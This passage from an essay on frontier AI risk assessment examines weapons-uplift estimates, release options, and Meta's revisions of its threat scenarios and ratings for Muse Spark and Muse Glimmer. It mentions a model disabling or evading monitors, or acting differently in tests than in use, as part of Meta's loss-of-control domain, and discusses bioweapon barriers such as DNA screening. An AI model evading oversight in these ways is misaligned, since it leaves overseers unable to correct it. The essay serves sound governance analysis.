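A figure such as 1.0 per cent a year can suggest knowledge that nobody has. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concerns that uncertain data, variable conditions and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to measure how much AI helps in biology, or to set a credible baseline. Anterola and colleagues accept this for biological weapons. Researchers can check cyber estimates against breach reports and other records, but almost nobody attempts a sophisticated biological attack, so there are no outcomes to check biological estimates against. They therefore calculated losses for cyberattacks but gave no casualty figure for biology.

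Some models replace a missing number with one from elsewhere. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) multiplies the chances of success for the steps in building a biological weapon, then scales the result using the 30 mass murders recorded in 2017. But people who commit mass murder may have little in common with those who would try to build such a weapon.

The historical record of weapons plots is more relevant, but it contains few cases. For biological weapons, Gupta and colleagues set Amazon's threshold at a 4 per cent chance of mass casualties. They based it on the four plots, in a database of 89, that had caused at least ten casualties. None had caused 100 or more. The threshold is a reasonable upper bound, since finding no cases in 89 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent. But one more attack of that size, with between ten and 99 casualties, would have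 raised it above 5 per cent.

Experts can also badly misjudge figures that researchers later measure. Before Active Site published its laboratory trial, forecasters estimated how many beginners would complete the three core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast was 12 per cent for the group with only the internet and 27 per cent for the group with AI. The actual figures were about 7 per cent with only the internet and 5 per cent with AI. Specialists in biosecurity and virology were less accurate than the superforecasters. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, although they had earlier underestimated how soon it would do well on the virology test.

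The usual reply is that assessors who avoid numbers are still guessing. An assessor who writes that a barrier "significantly" limits the risk has made an estimate, but nobody can tell what it is or show that it was wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage is more useful because people can compare it with what happens. The laboratory forecasts support this argument, since their errors became obvious only because the forecasters had given numbers. Most of the forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic.

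This is a good reason to make the calculation, but a weaker reason to base a decision on its total. The cyber study's researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. If Righetti's estimates were a company's only evidence, and its limit on annual risk were anywhere between 0.15 and 13 per cent, the company could not confidently judge from the calculation whether a model was acceptable. It could still use the calculation to decide which estimate to improve first, or to see whether one form of release is clearly safer than another, because rough orders of magnitude are often enough for those purposes.

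### Choosing how to release the model

A company usually has more choices than releasing the model or abandoning it. Each requires different evidence about the remaining barriers.

| Choice | What the assessor has to show |
|---|---|
| Continue development without releasing the model | The harm from theft or misuse by insiders is within the limit |
| Restrict access to approved users | The harm from people who could get approval is within the limit |
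| Host the model for the public with mitigations, and withhold the weights | The harm that remains after mitigations is within the limit for every plausible strength of the barrier |
| Publish the weights | The harm is within the limit without refusals or monitoring, for as long as people use copies |

In the four-stage example, the model adds 225 expected deaths a year without mitigations, which is over the limit. Suppose tests show that refusals and monitoring would prevent 80 per cent of the added deaths, leaving 45. Even if B were 0.2, the top of its plausible range, the total would be 90, still under the limit. The company could therefore host the model with these mitigations without settling the dispute about B. Without the mitigations, it would have to show that fewer than about four groups in 100 could get the input.

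The calculation is often most useful for showing that an affordable mitigation keeps the harm within the limit across the whole range, because the company then doesn't have to rely on a barrier it cannot inspect. The tests of the mitigation then need to be reliable, because the result would depend on B again if the mitigation prevented only half the added deaths.

Restricting access to the model reduces risk less if it keeps out the same people as the materials barrier. In the example of 100 actors, suppose credential checks exclude every unskilled actor but none of the skilled ones. The model still adds 0.5 expected successes, about 60 per cent of the original 0.84. A professional background that helps someone buy materials may also help them get approval to use the model, so assessors shouldn't treat access checks and materials controls as independent protections. The company would need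 another measure to stop the skilled actors, such as monitoring approved users.

Anterola and colleagues make a similar allowance in their cyber estimates. They assume that approved-user access cuts harm from the least skilled attackers to 0.1 per cent of its level under public access, but harm from state attackers only to 9 per cent, because states can pose as legitimate customers. They chose these figures without measuring them. The general pattern is plausible, but the percentages are not evidence that any particular company's checks work.

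### Hosted access and published weights

A company can add safeguards to a model it hosts, or withdraw it, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them or stop people from removing the refusals and connecting the model to any tools. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing the weights doubles the harm compared with ordinary public access. This is also their own estimate, and it compares annual harm, so it doesn't account for how long the danger lasts.

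Suppose only two groups in 100 can get the input today, but the controls are weakening, so B is 0.02 in the first year and rises by 0.02 every year. With the other values unchanged and no mitigations, the model adds 45 expected deaths in the first year, 90 in the second and 135 in the third. It would pass an assessment at release and for another year after that.

The total is 135 expected deaths if the company hosts the model and withdraws it at the end of the second year, and 2,475 if it publishes the weights and people use them for ten years. An assessor who looked only at the first year would see no difference between the two. Before recommending publication, the assessor needs to estimate the barrier in later years and count the harm over the whole period.

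For biological weapons, such a forecast is especially uncertain. Anterola and colleagues call any reassurance from physical barriers "a monitored, time-limited assumption", because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening those barriers. A company that hosts its model can use such an assumption if it does the monitoring. If it had published the weights, it could only warn governments and suppliers when the barriers weakened.

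The ten-year total would be too high if better models without effective safeguards became available, because the old model would then add little risk. But if other companies protect their better models well, the old model's weights could remain the best tool available to someone planning an attack.

Hosting has limits too. Withdrawing a model does not take back the advice it has already given or the skills people have learned from it. And if someone steals the weights, the company faces the same problem as if it had published them.

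Outside barriers and the developer's own measures can work well together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The figure fell to 0.4 per cent, close to the original estimate of 0.3 per cent, if companies also kept their weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These are forecasts of what the measures would achieve if adopted, and by late 2026 neither the United States nor the EU had a general screening requirement in force. A company that expects such a requirement can host its model now and consider publishing the weights once the rules have proved effective.

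## Updating the scenario list and re-assessing models

A rating that relies on an outside barrier can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. If the licence requirement at stage B lapses, a group that previously couldn't get the controlled input may be able to get it, and the same model then makes the catastrophe possible. Developers therefore have to keep reviewing both their list of threat scenarios and their ratings. Changing the list can correct a mistake, but it can also lower the rating of a model that is as dangerous as before.

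### What triggers a review

| Event | Example | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains a capability | More training makes it better at diagnosing failed experiments at stage C | The model's rating |
| The model gets new tools or more users | A chat model becomes an agent that can contact sellers | The model's rating, starting with stage B |
| An incident | Someone gets further along a pathway than assessors thought possible | The scenario list and the ratings that depend on it |
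| An outside control changes | The licence requirement at stage B lapses | Every rating that relied on the requirement |
| A fixed date | A year has passed since the last review | The whole list |

Meta has rules for most of these events. It publishes a preparedness report, its account of a model's risks, for each model it trains from scratch and for any update that uses substantially more computing, crosses a risk threshold or adds tools that materially increase dangerous capabilities. It promises to revise a report promptly if a change in circumstances, such as a major incident or a move from closed access to open weights, materially alters the assessment.

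A model with only smaller modifications keeps the rating of the underlying model, even if the changes slightly increase dangerous capabilities. Several such changes could add up to a large increase, so a developer should compare each version with the last one it fully tested, not just the previous one.

Meta's examples of triggers don't include a change in an outside control, though its general wording would cover one. This trigger is the easiest to miss. Meta's engineers know when they have added a tool, but nobody was required to tell AI developers when the US chemical security programme lapsed in 2023. An assessor who relies on a barrier should record who can confirm that it still holds and when to ask them again.

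The time between assessments affects how long a model stays in use after it exceeds the company's limit. In the earlier example of weakening controls, this happens in the third year. A company that checks annually finds out at the start of that year and can withdraw the model, while one that checks every three years leaves it in use, resulting in 135 expected deaths.

### Who changes the list and which models get new ratings

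At Meta, staff and, where relevant, outside experts look for new outcomes and scenarios through workshops, research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer then confirm the revised framework. The same two people assign each model's rating before mitigations and decide whether the model can be deployed, so they control both the decision and the list it depends on. An internal governance team reviews the company's practices and the board oversees compliance, but no outsider has to approve a change.

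Once a scenario is on the list, staff identify the capabilities it would require and design tests for them. In April 2026, Meta added one such capability, knowledge of operational methods that could make an attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published that month, includes one set of tests on carrying out an attack and two on acquiring, producing and delivering chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 92.0 on the operational tests, 66.7 on the chemical ones and 50.0 on the biological ones. Two of the three open-source models Meta used for comparison scored zero on the chemical tests.

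These tests include acquisition, so they come closer to stage B than general science tests do, but they still don't show how a seller would act. The comparison models are useful because a new test has no track record. If every model passed, or none did, the developer would learn little from the result. The developer should also set the pass mark before seeing the score of the model it wants to release.

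After revising its framework, Meta "may choose to reevaluate certain models", wording it also used in 2025. A model released under the old list can therefore keep its rating indefinitely, even if Meta now tests new models for a danger it had overlooked.

A better rule would be to re-rate every model still in use whose rating depended on whatever has changed. If the assessors recorded the barriers they relied on, they can look up the affected models. A new scenario could affect any model, so the company should start with the most capable ones and those whose weights it has published. It can't recall published weights, but it could use a new rating to decide whether to warn governments and suppliers, and whether to publish the next model's weights.

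### Meta's lists of 2025 and 2026

The table compares the chemical and biological entries in Meta's February 2025 and April 2026 frameworks. "CB" marks an outcome, and the numbered entries are scenarios.

| February 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1: known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill | The same, with "or" for "and" | Minor rewording |
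| 1.1: small cells acquire the scientific and operational capabilities to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Scientific capabilities only; chemical or biological work | Reworded |
| 1.2: small cells can consistently carry out complex biological laboratory protocols | – | Dropped |
| – | 1.2: small cells acquire capabilities to increase the impact of otherwise low-impact attacks | Added |
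| CB 2: high-impact biological weapons spread to highly skilled people | Biological or chemical weapons | Widened |
| 2.1: a skilled, well-resourced group can procure a high-impact biological agent and scale up production | Biological or chemical agent | Kept and widened |
| 2.2: such a group can improve a medium-impact biological agent to match a high-impact one | Any lower-impact agent | Widened |
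| CB 3 and 3.1: a group with extensive resources can speed up development of a novel biological agent | The same | None |

Most of the changes broaden the list. Scenario 1.1 is also easier to meet, because a model now needs to provide only the scientific part of what a small cell lacks. The drawback is that meeting it reveals less about the rest of the pathway.

The dropped scenario, the old 1.2, depended most clearly on hands-on skill, so a laboratory trial like Active Site's would have been direct evidence about it. Such a trial is still relevant to scenario 1.1, but no remaining scenario requires consistent success in the lab. The effect on ratings may be small, because a model that met the old 1.2 would probably also meet the easier 1.1.

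In both lists, procurement appears only in scenario 2.1, which concerns skilled people with ample resources. Neither list has a scenario in which an untrained group tries to get restricted materials, although a materials barrier is most likely to stop this kind of group. If a model made stage B easier for such a group, assessors would have no scenario that directly described the change. The 2025 procedure of turning each remaining barrier into a scenario could have filled this gap, but Meta has abandoned it.

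The cyber list became looser in one respect and stricter in another. In 2025, the first scenario involved breaking into a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. In 2026, the target needs only the security typical of its kind, but the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

None of these changes to the chemical, biological and cyber scenarios appear in Meta's change log. There are smaller inconsistencies too. The log has no entry for version 1.1, although an archived copy of the 2025 framework carries that label. In its April report on Muse Spark, Meta describes CB 1 as covering "low/medium-impact" weapons, but the framework issued three weeks earlier limits CB 1 to medium-impact ones. This may be loose wording, but it leaves readers unsure which definition the assessors used.

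The log does record the largest addition, a domain for loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It has two outcomes:

- Meta loses the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, either because AI development outpaces testing or because a model's behaviour in tests does not predict its behaviour in use.
- Meta loses the ability to monitor a model in operation, either because the model disables the monitors or because it evades them.

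Here Meta lists the failure of a barrier as the outcome, instead of the harm that might follow. Its reason is that many routes to a catastrophe pass through the same few controls, while the resulting harms are hard to foresee. This is a sensible way to find barriers that lie on every route. But these barriers are the company's own tests and monitors, so none is equivalent to the licence requirement at stage B, which would hold even if the developer made a mistake.

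### Muse Spark from April to July

Meta assessed three versions of Muse Spark in three months, all under the April 2026 scenario list. The first powered Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Muse Spark Contemplating coordinated several agents to reason for longer, and Muse Spark 1.1 was also available to outside developers.

| | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
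| Access | Meta AI | Text chat in Meta AI, without user tools | Meta AI, and a developer service with tools |
| Chemical and biological, before mitigations | High | High | High |
| Cyber, before mitigations | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| All domains, after mitigations | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

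The chemical and biological rating stayed High because each version performed too well for Meta to rule out a substantial contribution to a scenario. Meta does not appear to have used a materials barrier to lower any of these ratings. It relied on refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse to reduce the remaining risk.

For Contemplating, Meta ran only the tests most relevant to a chat system with better reasoning. It kept the earlier cyber rating without new tests of the model as an agent because users could not connect the tools needed for cyberattacks, and because Meta had already assumed access to those tools in April, when it found that the first Muse Spark fell short of High. Meta also judged that Contemplating's design would add little "for a given token budget", meaning the same amount of generated text.

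That last comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that Contemplating uses substantially more computing than Muse Spark to answer a question. The July report later gave Meta some support, since the first Muse Spark stopped improving on a standard set of hacking challenges at about 300,000 tokens of output, even with a larger budget. That result doesn't show what several coordinated agents would have achieved.

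The cyber rating changed with Muse Spark 1.1, which was much more capable. It solved 92.9 per cent of those challenges on the first attempt, up from 65.4 per cent. Its score on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities in real software rose from 43.5 to 59.0 per cent. Its deployment also changed, and outside developers could now give it tools and build their own agents with it.

The better scores must account for at least part of the change in rating, because the scenario list had not changed and the April assessment had already assumed that attackers had tools, so wider access cannot be the full explanation. However, there was little direct evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack. In simulated attacks across several machines, its success rate rose only from 0.0 to 0.5 per cent, and it turned known vulnerabilities into working attacks in 5 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit.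 Meta says it adopted the High rating conservatively because it could not rule that rating out.

An outside test supports the lower rating for the first version. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not complete a full attack scenario. Irregular, a security company, ran the test as part of a new collaboration with Meta, and Meta also used some of the same tests. The report is therefore a useful check on the results, but not a fully independent view of what should count as High.

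Although the chemical and biological rating did not change in July, one of the new scores should have prompted another look at stage B. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 63.2 on an agent test that includes evading the screening of DNA orders, compared with 54.1 for the first version. Solving such a task on a computer does not mean a supplier would fill the order, since suppliers may also check the customer. But an assessor who counted screening as a barrier in April should have asked in July whether it still deserved the same weight.

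Meta did not report new results in July for its tests on acquiring, producing and delivering weapons, and referred readers to the April report instead. The rating was already High, but new results could still have shown which barriers had weakened, and therefore where the mitigations needed to be strongest.

Meta also postponed part of the assessment. In April, Meta said Muse Spark might pose similar risks for CB 3 (novel biological weapons), but that it would assess them fully "when triggered by future deployments". It repeated this in June. In July, it gave outside developers access with tools, and ran tests with biological design software that it considers relevant to skilled users. But it confirmed the High rating only for CB 1 and CB 2, and gave no separate verdict on CB 3. A developer that postpones an assessment should name the deployment that will trigger it, so outsiders can tell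 when it is due.

The results for that design software also show how hard it is to compare reports. In April, Meta reported an average score of 46.2 for the first Muse Spark. In July, it listed the same model at 39.2 and Muse Spark 1.1 at 55.2. The improvement is 16 points by the July figures but only 9 if measured from the April score. Meta may have changed the test or the way it ran the model, but it doesn't explain the difference alongside the July result.

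### Models with open weights

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a personal computer. According to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta did not consider Muse Glimmer "Frontier AI" under its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed it as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in all three domains.

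Meta ran new tests for chemical and biological risks, including its tests of the bottlenecks that real attackers face. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, still well above the expert average of 22.1 per cent. Meta argued that the model was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open ones. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate what one more model adds, but its baseline includes existing AI, which Meta's 2026 test for new outcomes excludes.

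Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control ratings from those of the first Muse Spark because Muse Glimmer was broadly weaker. In April, Meta excluded the possibility that someone might retrain Muse Spark for malicious purposes because users did not have its weights, but anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer. Meta's framework requires tests that include retraining before Meta publishes the weights of a frontier model, but Muse Glimmer did not meet the definition of one. A weaker model may well be safe even after retraining, but the April assessment can't establish that.

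A more capable model may follow. LLM Reference, a database of models, lists Muse Spark 1.2 as released on 5 August without its weights. On 10 August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to publish the weights within weeks. Meta released the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September and kept it proprietary, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

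Meta promises an updated report for changes such as publishing the weights of 1.2. If 1.2 is rated High before mitigations, as 1.1 was, the company would need protections that survive retraining. Without them, it would have to keep the weights private or find grounds for a lower initial rating. Adding a barrier to the scenario list could provide those grounds, so revisions to the list need the closest scrutiny when they could affect a decision like this.

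### When a revision lowers a rating

Adding a scenario can only raise a rating or leave it unchanged when the scenarios are alternative routes, because the most dangerous route determines the rating. If the scenarios are successive steps on one route, the hardest step determines the rating, so adding another step can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

In 2025, Meta seemed to treat scenarios both as alternative routes to an outcome and as steps on one route. Any one scenario could make a model Critical, but adding scenarios for the remaining barriers could lower the rating to High. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by stating whether each new scenario is another route or another step, and showing where it belongs in the AND/OR tree.

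A task the model can't help with is a barrier only if the group can't complete it without the model. Without this rule, a company could lower almost any rating by describing the pathway in more detail, because every pathway contains some task the model can't help with.

Assessors can check a revision by recalculating the pathway. Suppose the group has a 0.5 chance of completing stage D, and the assessors split it into two steps with chances of about 0.71 each. The product is still about 0.5, so the group's overall chance stays at 0.005. If the overall chance falls to 0.0005, the assessors have added an obstacle that stops nine in ten groups that would otherwise succeed, and they need evidence that it exists.

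There are good reasons to let companies lower ratings when they revise them. A first scenario list is bound to be incomplete, and controls can improve. Once the new American rules on DNA screening apply in full, tests may show that stage B has become much harder for some groups. If a company could never lower a rating, it would have less reason to commission those tests, and researchers might lose access to a useful model for no benefit. The company might also hesitate to add broad scenarios if it could never narrow them.

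A revision is more convincing when it follows new evidence about the world than when it follows an inconvenient test score. Four defences help outsiders tell the two apart:

- **Fixed criteria.** Before testing a model, the developer writes down what evidence would show that a barrier holds for each kind of group, and what would show that it has failed. It can't anticipate every barrier, but it can apply the same standard to any it discovers later.
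- **A dated change log.** The log gives the old and new wording of each scenario, the reason for the change, and the date on which the team first saw the model's results. Meta's log has dates but gives no reasons, and it omits many of the changes.
- **Outside review.** People who know the control at stage B judge the evidence without knowing the model's score or what rating the company wants. They can see confidential details that the company can't publish.
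- **Ratings under both lists.** The developer rates the model under the old list and the new one, and publishes both results.

The last of these shows most clearly what a revision has done. Suppose a company reports that its old model was Critical and its new one is High. The new model looks safer, but rating both models under both lists might give the following results.

| | Old list | New list |
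|---|---|---|
| Old model | Critical | High |
| New model | Critical | High |

The improvement comes entirely from the list. This comparison takes little work when the company already has results for the old scenarios, since it mostly has to apply different rules to those results. The comparison can't show which list is right, so outside reviewers still have to examine the new barrier.

If a revision raises a rating, the company should apply the new restrictions immediately. If it lowers one, the company should keep the old restrictions until the outside review is complete. A company that wants to publish the weights should wait for stronger evidence because it can't undo the release.

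### What the law requires

Reviews are no longer entirely voluntary. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the Code, although the test that triggers a review of Meta's 2026 framework is very close to the one in the Code. The Act still applies to models that Meta offers in the EU, so Meta has to show compliance another way.

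California's SB 53 places its main duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act after passing it, and the final version largely follows California's approach.

| Law | In force | Review of the framework | New or updated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 | Signatories review it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, and record how and why they change it | Signatories update a model's report when the reasons for accepting its risk are materially undermined, and normally every six months for their most capable models |
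| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | At least once a year; the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California; developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Developers should check its review duties and start date separately, because complying with California's law may not be enough.

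The EU Code and California's law both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So a company may still have to explain how it assesses nuclear risk, even if it leaves nuclear weapons off its own list because the materials are hard to get.

California's requirement that developers justify changes could also apply to scenario lists, but only if a change is "material". Dropping a scenario about laboratory work might qualify because it affects what a developer tests for, though a company could reply that another scenario covers the same danger. Neither California's law nor the EU Code requires developers to publish ratings under both the old and new lists, so a company can meet its duty to explain a revision without showing how much the revision changed its models' ratings.
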